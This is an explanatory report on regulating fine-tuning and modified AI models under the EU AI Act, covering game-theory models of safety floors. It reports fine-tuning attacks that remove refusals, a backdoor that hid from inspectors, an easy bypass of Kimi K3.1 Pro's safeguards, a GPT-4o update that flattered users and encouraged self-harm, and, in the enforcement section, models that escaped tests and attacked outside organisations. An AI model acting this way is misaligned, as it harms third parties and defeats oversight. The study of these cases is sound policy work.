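When a developer offers fine-tuning as a service, customers send in their data and the developer trains the model on its own machines. The developer can therefore screen the data, mix in safety examples, test the new version before the customer gets access, and filter the model's answers afterwards.

These measures were weak in 2023. OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples that Qi and colleagues submitted. GPT-4 caught all 100 when the researchers had it check them, so better screening was possible. But ten examples with nothing openly harmful in them passed every filter the team tried and still raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. Adding 100 safety examples cut it to 23.0%, still far above the original rate.

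Retesting can also miss a backdoor. The researchers trained one into a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and to 63.3% when the hidden trigger was present, so an inspector who didn't know the trigger could easily have passed the model.

Henderson and colleagues concluded that the risks of a hosted model with a fine-tuning service are much closer to those of an open-weight model than people assume, and that lawmakers should worry less about the distinction. They were right about how cheaply customers could remove refusals at the time, but the distinction matters much more once somebody discovers a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with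 the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not withdraw the copies people had already downloaded.

A host can also decline to offer fine-tuning for its most capable models, or offer it only to customers it has vetted. The developer of an open-weight model cannot restrict fine-tuning after release. Hossain and colleagues explain that defences applied during or after fine-tuning need someone in control of the process, so an open-weight model keeps only the protection built into its weights.

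According to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the Beijing company Moonshot AI reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes an unusually frank account by the company of how it measured and cut the model's skill at writing working exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. But he also notes that the model differs from its predecessor, Kimi K3, mainly in the training after pretraining, and Kimi K3's weights were already public. If the cut came from that later training, the experiments above give little reason to expect it to survive a determined effort to reverse it.

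### Three duties a law could impose

Suppose a law requires Tarn, the fictional company, to fine-tune its model to refuse requests about nerve agents, and the fine-tuned model refuses all 200 test requests. If Tarn hosts the model, this is a reasonable start, and the law can also require Tarn to screen customers' training data and retest each customised version. If Tarn publishes the weights, it has complied at release, but the law does not control what happens to the refusals afterwards.

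Lawmakers could instead impose a result duty, requiring Tarn to show that its safeguard lasts. They would have to specify how much tampering the model must withstand, and researchers have not agreed on whether to measure tampering in steps, tokens, computation or effort. A safeguard that holds against one attack can fail against another. Outsiders often break defences much sooner than their inventors reported, so somebody other than Tarn should run the test.

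Setting the pass mark would be harder still. If the law required resistance to $50 worth of fine-tuning, Tarn might pass with a model that a determined group could unlock for $100. If it required resistance to $1 million worth, probably no model that had learned the relevant chemistry would pass, and the duty would amount to a ban on publishing such models. Some lawmakers may want that, but they should say so. Timing is also a problem, because Tarn has to filter its data before pretraining. If the final test shows that the filter failed, Tarn may have to train the model again from the beginning.

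The third option is a duty to test the model after modification. Testers assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so they remove them themselves and measure how dangerous the resulting model is. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) likewise states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning.

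Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the modified versions performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capabilities. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

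This seems the most useful of the three duties for open-weight models, because the test result is still informative after the model's refusals are gone. Developers can already run such tests, although few have. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported them before release. A law could combine the duty with a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model as a service and watches for problems while the model can still be withdrawn.

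The duty also has weaknesses. OpenAI tested its own model and made its own decision. The results of such tests are limited to the worst that the testers managed to produce, and later attackers may have better methods, data or tools. Comparison with existing open-weight models is also an unreliable standard, because if each new release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass while the total danger keeps growing.

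A law could also require whoever modifies a model to test it again. European Union guidelines use a computation threshold to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. But the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would probably miss an attack of that size, and an attacker is unlikely to file a report. Retesting by downstream developers makes more sense as protection against accidents like the one with the school app, whichever company the law makes responsible for it.

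### Casual misuse

Supporters of a fine-tuning duty can reply that even a weak safeguard stops casual misuse. Most people use a model without modifying it. They lack the data, computing power and skills to fine-tune it, and a refusal may be enough to make them give up.

The research organisation FAR.AI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In the same test, FAR.AI also found an easy way around the safeguard that worked on nearly every request and required no fine-tuning.

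Another problem with the reply is that people who want an unsafe model don't each have to make one. With open weights, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the result with everybody else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Very large models have some protection because few people own the hardware to run trillions of weights, but someone who does could run a modified copy and sell access to it.

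The reply therefore holds best for hosted models, where casual users can't simply download an altered version, and for common harms such as fraud or harassment, where discouraging most of the people who try prevents much of the damage. It is much weaker for nerve agents, because a single group could do terrible harm, and a group with the money and skill to make the chemical could probably also pay $50 and find someone who can fine-tune a model.

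## The European Union's duties for models with systemic risk

China's rules apply once a company offers an AI service to the public. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also places duties on "providers", the companies that make the underlying models. All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including biological incidents, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control.

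These extra duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later.

### Which models count

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission's AI Office uses a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for treating a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The 10^25 threshold is half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model, so it also covers models behind today's frontier.

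Suppose Tarn, the fictional company, plans to train a model with 70 billion weights on 71 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the total is 6 × 70 billion × 71 trillion, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the threshold.

Article 52 (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*) requires Tarn to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Tarn can do the calculation before training starts, so the deadline may pass before the model exists. Tarn may then argue that its model is an exception. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), the argument must be based on the model's capabilities, so having few users would presumably not be enough.

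The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

The threshold is based on the concept of high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg point out that if this means the most advanced models at any given moment, a model would drop out of the category whenever better ones appeared, even though it had become no safer. They favour a fairly fixed standard, partly because the Act uses a fixed number of FLOP.

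### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 sets out four safety duties. RGPD's *Article 55* reproduces the wording of the first two in full. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use;
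- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure against theft and attack.

These are broad principles of the kind Schuett and colleagues recommend. Tarn has to test whether its model helps with nerve agents, but the Act doesn't specify the test questions or a passing score. Tarn must also mitigate any risk it finds, but it may use any method that works, such as fine-tuning, filtering its training data or restricting access. If the model gives usable help on 30 of 200 test requests, Article 55 doesn't establish whether Tarn has done enough.

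The Act also has no approval stage. Tarn must tell the Commission that the model exists, but it can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission can intervene later.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

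If Tarn signed, it would go through these steps before release:

1. It writes a framework that fixes in advance how it will measure systemic risks and how much risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.
3. It evaluates the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harms are, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
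4. It writes a Model Report for the AI Office, which describes the model, the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead.

The Code lists fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as one example of a safeguard, along with filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, and releasing the model in stages. Tarn's safeguards must be robust enough under adversarial pressure, which under the Code includes fine-tuning attacks. Tarn must also consider how it will release the model, so refusal training that is good enough for a hosted model may not be good enough for one with open weights. These requirements come close to a duty to show that the safeguard lasts, although the Code does not specify how much tampering it must withstand.

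The timing of the Model Report limits its use as a check. A signatory must finish its assessment before release, but it need not give the AI Office the report until the day the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. Officials may therefore first read about the nerve-agent tests when customers are already using the model.

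The Code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that could raise the risk. This exception should mainly cover small updates, because a new flagship model nearly always scores higher than its predecessor.

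The second exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators early enough and finds none. The Code suggests a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A company that relies on this exception has to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible in a field with few testers, but a company that sets very demanding qualifications or offers unattractive terms could end up testing alone. The AI Office would have to examine how the company conducted its search.

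After release, signatories report serious incidents within set deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people's health, rights or property.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were on the Commission's first list of signatories to the Code in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on that first list.

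A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It has to design its own way of complying and persuade the Commission that this is adequate, and the Commission warned in 2025 that such companies could expect more requests for information. Signatories may get some credit if the Commission fines them. The companies that did not sign are some of the best-known makers of open-weight models, for which the Code's requirement of robust safeguards is hardest to meet.

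### Who checks the provider's work

The provider does the first tests itself. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can request documents and information. If these are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how providers must give technical access to a model, how the Commission selects experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before a fine.

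The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the Scientific Panel can issue an alert about a model, which allows the Commission to request information, run an evaluation or demand measures.

The possible measures are in the official text, the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission may request that a provider:

- take steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties for all general-purpose models;
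- mitigate a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The first power does not mention Article 55, so if Tarn tested its model badly, the Commission could not use that power simply to order better tests. It would instead have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, restrict or withdraw the model, or fine Tarn for the breach. The two sides would probably talk first, because Article 93 provides for a "structured dialogue" before any formal request.

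The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, while Tarn, with a turnover of €100 million, could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

Using these powers requires staff. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. At the end of July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026) described a new enforcement team of 38. The organisation Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

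### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Its main effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. It did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk. Lawfare noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over these models, and those powers began on schedule.

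Under the amended Act, the AI Office also enforces the rules on AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, so it can examine both Tarn's model and Tarn's chatbot. If another company builds a chatbot on Tarn's model, a national authority normally supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises only the model.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the requests concerned security, independent external testing and monitoring after release.

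By then, some models had broken out of their test environments. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

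In May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to send the Commission the report that the AI Act required. The duty to report already applied at the time, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The case shows how much the system depends on companies reporting their own incidents.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took a harder tone, saying that providers should get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with specific incidents. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

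A few days later, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised the report two days later, when the Commission's position was that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Four months after the powers began, the public record contains questions and warnings but no fine or recall.

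Observers disagree about what is missing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls the information requests necessary but not enough. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, thinks the legal powers are adequate but the AI Office needs political backing, money and expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks the powers themselves are limited, because a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses a different one. He wants regulators to spell out possible measures in advance, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its maker has fixed the problem.

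### Models still in testing

The investigations may depend on whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development work on a model before its release. Constantin cites lawyers who think this exemption applies to the incidents because they happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel describes the Act to Soares as product legislation, centred on when a product enters the market.

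The Commission takes a wider view, and told Soares that a provider's duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 partly supports this, since it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

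The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which could matter if a model breaks into another company's computers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition well. Internal use could also matter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can place a model on the market without offering it to anyone, by using it in internal processes that are essential for a product or service it sells. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's public products might therefore count as being on the market, but one that never leaves the test environment, or was never supposed to, probably would not.

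Under the narrow reading, a provider would have to run dangerous tests for the sake of the public but would owe the public no duty under the Act to run them safely. The tests that Article 55 requires include cybersecurity evaluations, and some of the escapes happened during such evaluations.

### When fine-tuning creates a new provider

A company that adapts Tarn's model needs to know whether it takes on Tarn's duties. If it only builds the model into an app, it does not become the model's provider. The Act is much less clear about a company that fine-tunes the model. Article 25, which sets out how responsibility can pass from one company to another, covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. When a model is modified, Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the provider's duties to the modification, for example to documenting the new training data, but it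 does not clearly identify who that provider is.

Hacker and Holweg conclude that some companies that fine-tune models must count as providers. The original developer often doesn't know about the modification, so holding that developer responsible for it makes little sense. In their hypothetical example, an organisation fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and turns it into a hate bot. If only the original developer counted as a provider, nobody would have to assess the risks of the new version.

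Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation its training used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

For Tarn's model, the threshold is a third of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a farm-supply company fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of manuals and customer questions, about as much text as 75 novels. At six operations per weight per token, as before, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million, or about 4 × 10^18 FLOP.

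| Training of a model with 70 billion weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn's original training | 71 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | 300% |
| The one-third line | 24 trillion | 10^25 | 100% |
| A very large fine-tuning job | 1 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 0.004% |
| The farm-supply company's fine-tuning | 10 million | 4 × 10^18 | 0.00004% |

The company would have to do about 2.4 million times as much training, using 24 trillion tokens, before it became a provider. At that scale, building its own model might make as much sense as fine-tuning an existing one.

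The Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Its *General FAQ* explains that the Act balances innovation and regulation, and that not every modification or fine-tuning should count as creating a new model. A single number is also practical because a small firm can check it in a few minutes, without needing a lawyer to argue about risk. In the guidelines, the Commission accepted that few modifications would cross the threshold at first, but expected more to do so as companies used more computation to adapt models.

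The amount of computation is a poor measure of the change in risk, since the experiments on fine-tuning found that a handful of examples can undo a model's refusals. The hate bot would also stay far below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg call FLOP thresholds crude, but they say the same of alternatives such as benchmark scores or the number of weights. They are particularly concerned about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may need little computation and still have most of the large one's abilities, so they would treat it like the original unless there is evidence to the contrary.

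They propose keeping a computation threshold and adding a second test, "consequence scanning", in which the company works through what its modification could lead to and whether it creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. They combine this with an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how hard they are to detect. The farm-supply company would have to consider whether training on pesticide manuals had made the model more willing to explain nerve agents, however little computation the training had used.

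They would also split the testing between Tarn and the farm-supply company. Tarn would test the original model with standard benchmarks and keep a copy of it. The farm-supply company would test its own version in the setting where customers use it. If that version later gave dangerous advice, investigators could ask both models the same question and see whether the fault came from Tarn's original model or from the fine-tuning. A public database would record models and their modifications, and small firms would have simpler ways to comply.

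This would catch cases that the one-third rule misses, but it would lose much of the rule's simplicity. Thousands of businesses fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and each would have to do at least a short assessment to learn whether it was a provider. Each would also make that first judgement itself, with an incentive to find that nothing important had changed. A reasonable compromise might require the scan only when the original model carries systemic risk, because a mistake there could do the most damage.

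For now, a modified model below the threshold can still come under other parts of the Act because of its use. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to assess a few job applicants and thereby becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system, even if a person checks the results. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and they would not apply to the farm-supply company's chatbot anyway.

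## A model of whether to regulate the developer or the company that adapts its model

Under the EU's one-third threshold, almost no company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties. A law could instead regulate only these companies, since they know best how customers will use the product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of how people or companies respond to one another's choices, to show that such a law can make products less safe than no law would.

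### Two companies and a safety floor

The model has a developer, such as Tarn, and a company that adapts the developer's AI for a particular market, such as the farm-supply company. Both can spend money on safety. Tarn might filter its training data and test for dangerous capabilities, while the farm-supply company might check the chatbot's answers about pesticides and monitor its mistakes.

The simplest version treats safety as a single number that starts at zero. The companies then act in this order:

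1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one company, for both or for neither.
2. Tarn raises safety to a level d.
3. The farm-supply company sees what Tarn has done and raises safety to a final level s, or drops the product.
4. The product earns revenue, which the companies split in agreed shares. If either has dropped out, both earn nothing.

Tarn's floor applies to d and the farm-supply company's floor applies to s. Revenue is r × s, so customers pay more for a safer product. Tarn receives a share δ of the revenue, and the farm-supply company receives the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of its own improvement, so every further step costs more than the last:

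- Tarn's profit = δrs − c₀d²
- The farm-supply company's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − d)²

Here c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety work is for each company. In the paper's main example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1. Suppose also that the companies split the revenue equally, so δ is ½.

Without a rule, the farm-supply company keeps improving the product until a further step would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. It stops after adding (1 − δ)r / 2c₁, which is 0.25. Tarn does the same calculation and stops at δr / 2c₀, also 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns ½ × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

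### How a weak floor backfires

Now suppose the regulator requires the farm-supply company to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.4 and requires nothing of Tarn. Although the product already reaches 0.5, this minimum changes what happens if Tarn does less.

Without the floor, the farm-supply company would add 0.25 to whatever Tarn supplied. If Tarn did nothing, the product would reach only 0.25 and Tarn's revenue would fall by half. With the floor, the farm-supply company has to make up any shortfall. If Tarn did nothing, the company would spend 0.4², or 0.16, and receive 0.20 in revenue, so it would still prefer to sell the product, at a profit of 0.04.

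Tarn can work this out in advance. If it keeps investing 0.25, it earns 0.1875. If it invests nothing, it receives half of 0.4, or 0.20, and has no costs. So Tarn stops investing in safety, and the farm-supply company invests just enough to comply. That is more than the farm-supply company invested before, but Tarn's reduction is larger, so the final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

This happens only if the floor is fairly close to the original safety level. In this example, Tarn gains by cutting its investment only if the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.3 would have no effect, and a floor of 0.5 or more could not lower safety. The headline of the news site Gizmodo's article on the study, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim* (Yildirim, 2026), is therefore too broad, because some weak rules have no effect.

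More generally, when Tarn can stop investing without driving the other company away, the harmful range is δr / 4c₀ wide, and it widens as Tarn's share of the revenue grows. If adaptation is expensive, Tarn may have to keep doing some safety work, because the farm-supply company would otherwise lose money and drop the product. But Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the one-number version, some weak floor on the adapting company backfires whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

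Renegotiating the revenue shares does not always prevent this. In the paper's example, the floor is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. Tarn's share rises to about 88%, the farm-supply company's profit falls to zero, and safety still falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The drop is tiny only because the floor is so close to the original level. The researchers also simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares, and some floors backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried.

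### Floors for both companies

Without a rule, each company underinvests because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the extra revenue. Both would earn more if both invested more, but the farm-supply company moves last and would profit from breaking a promise to do so. Tarn can foresee this, so it would hold back too. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties end up worse off because neither can rely on the other to cooperate.

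An enforceable floor for each company solves this problem. In the example, floors of 0.5 for Tarn and 1 for the final product double safety and raise each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25. They also maximize the companies' combined profit. The table compares these floors with other rules, using the same formulas and an equal split of revenue.

| Rule | Tarn's level | Final safety | Tarn's profit | Farm-supply company's profit |
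|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapting company only, floor of 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Adapting company only, floor of 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer only, floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Both, floors of 0.1 and 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| Both, floors of 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule on only the farm-supply company, which adapts the model, raises safety but lets Tarn leave so much of the work to that company that it earns nothing. A rule on Tarn alone never backfires, though Tarn pays for the improvement and the farm-supply company benefits from it.

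Regulating both companies can still reduce safety if Tarn's floor is too low, as with floors of 0.1 and 0.45. Under the formulas, safety cannot fall below 0.5 if the law requires Tarn to invest at least the 0.25 it would have invested anyway, because the farm-supply company still adds at least 0.25.

Stricter floors also eventually stop benefiting the companies. If the regulator raised both floors in the same proportion, to 0.75 and 1.5, each company would earn the same as with no rule. At 1 and 2, they would earn nothing. A regulator might still want floors that high, because people outside the two companies may value safety more than customers pay for it.

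### What the result depends on

The full model lets the companies invest in performance as well as safety. In the June 2025 version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one safety floor still backfires if the companies would invest in both without a rule. Whether they would depends on how much customers pay for each and on whether safety work makes performance much more expensive. The proof that both companies can gain from regulation also assumes that safety and performance don't reinforce each other too strongly. If they do, the market may already reward enough safety work.

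If customers pay only for performance, the companies do no safety work, so a floor cannot reduce it. A farmer might pay more for a chatbot that gives accurate advice about pesticides, but most victims of a nerve agent made with its help would not be its customers. Both the backfiring effect and the promise of higher profits from regulation are therefore more plausible for faults that customers notice than for catastrophic misuse.

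The model also assumes that the adapting company can add safety but cannot reduce it. In the fine-tuning experiments, however, even harmless training data weakened a language model's refusals. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and leave it for further work. The model also represents safety as a single number, which implies that one company's work can replace the other's. In practice, the farm-supply company could add an output filter but could not remove chemistry from data that Tarn had already used for pretraining.

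In the model, both companies know the costs in advance, and penalties are strict enough to make them comply. If Tarn stopped investing because it expected the farm-supply company to obey a floor of 0.4, and that company then ignored the rule, safety would fall to 0.25. The proofs also cover only one developer and one adapting company. Competition could change the result, because an adapting company that disliked Tarn's cuts might switch to another developer. Laufer and colleagues list this among the open questions.

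The final version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, which *PNAS* published in July 2026, cautions that the results describe what can happen in a stylised game. The numbers are illustrative, and the findings are not observations about current AI policy. Laufer adds in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure any existing law or help policymakers choose between liability, audits and taxes. The paper gives regulators a good reason to ask how Tarn would respond to a rule on its customers, but it does not estimate how often real developers would cut their safety work.

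### Three policies for modified models

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, start from a different problem in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which focuses on the EU and Britain. They use "downstream developer" to mean anyone who modifies another developer's foundation model, for example by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it.

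A company that adapts a model can weaken its safeguards or make it more capable, and a legitimate improvement can also help someone cause harm. The paper cites research by Davidson and colleagues, who found that most of the techniques they studied for improving a finished model raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. So a modification far below the EU's threshold could make a model much more capable, even if it left the refusals intact.

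Williams and colleagues consider three policies, which governments can combine.

**Duties on downstream developers.** The law could require the farm-supply company to test its modified model for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against the company that made the change. But that company may know too little about Tarn's model to find a problem, or have too little access to fix it.

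Downstream developers are also numerous, ranging from individuals to multinational companies. The paper reports that the Hugging Face platform hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets clients modify models, grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Rules covering all downstream developers would be hard to enforce and could discourage useful products.

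Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a downstream developer only if two conditions are met. First, its modification has created a new unacceptable risk or raised an existing risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely enough to have done so. Second, placing duties on the downstream developer would meaningfully reduce that risk beyond what duties on the original developer achieve. A law could identify these companies by a specific criterion, such as the amount of computation used, or a general one, such as whether the company has reason to believe it has made the model dangerous. A general criterion fits the purpose better and needs fewer updates, but it leaves companies less certain whether the law covers them.

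**Duties on the original developer.** The law could require Tarn to build in safeguards and limit how customers may modify its model. This would focus regulation on a few companies with money and expertise. But Tarn cannot foresee every modification, and the regulator might be unable to intervene directly when Tarn's safeguards fail. Tarn might also forbid harmless modifications to protect itself. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer impose limits.

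Governments could publish voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law, which lets people sue over harm, applies to companies that modify models. Neither step would add new regulation, but Williams and colleagues think this approach may not reduce the risks enough. Some downstream developers are malicious and would presumably ignore the guidance.

The paper recommends that governments issue guidance for both original and downstream developers, and that any law on original developers cover the risks of modification. It also recommends that governments monitor downstream developers and be ready to impose targeted duties on those who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Williams and colleagues expect duties on original developers to be necessary, but are less sure about duties on downstream developers. They acknowledge that verified cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly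 scarce, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. This scarcity supports waiting before regulating thousands of companies, though a government may not want to wait for a verified case when the risk is something like a biological attack.

An appendix to Williams and colleagues' preprint compares AI with other industries that have complex supply chains. It covers the regulation of generic drugs and of alterations to drugs, the certification of modified aircraft, and controls early in the chemical and food supply chains meant to prevent misuse or contamination later on. The aviation comparison probably suits a small number of major modifications best, because an authority can examine a proposed change to an aircraft but could hardly examine hundreds of thousands of modified AI models.

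Laufer also uses food to explain the backfiring effect. If a law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks. This example supports controls on suppliers for a different reason from GovAI's, which is that a rule covering only restaurants could make suppliers less careful.

### Where the two papers agree

Both papers support duties on the original developer, and neither supports regulating only the companies that adapt its model. GovAI's recommended order also works well in the game. A floor on Tarn alone cannot reduce safety, and if it holds Tarn to at least its existing effort, neither can a later floor on the farm-supply company.

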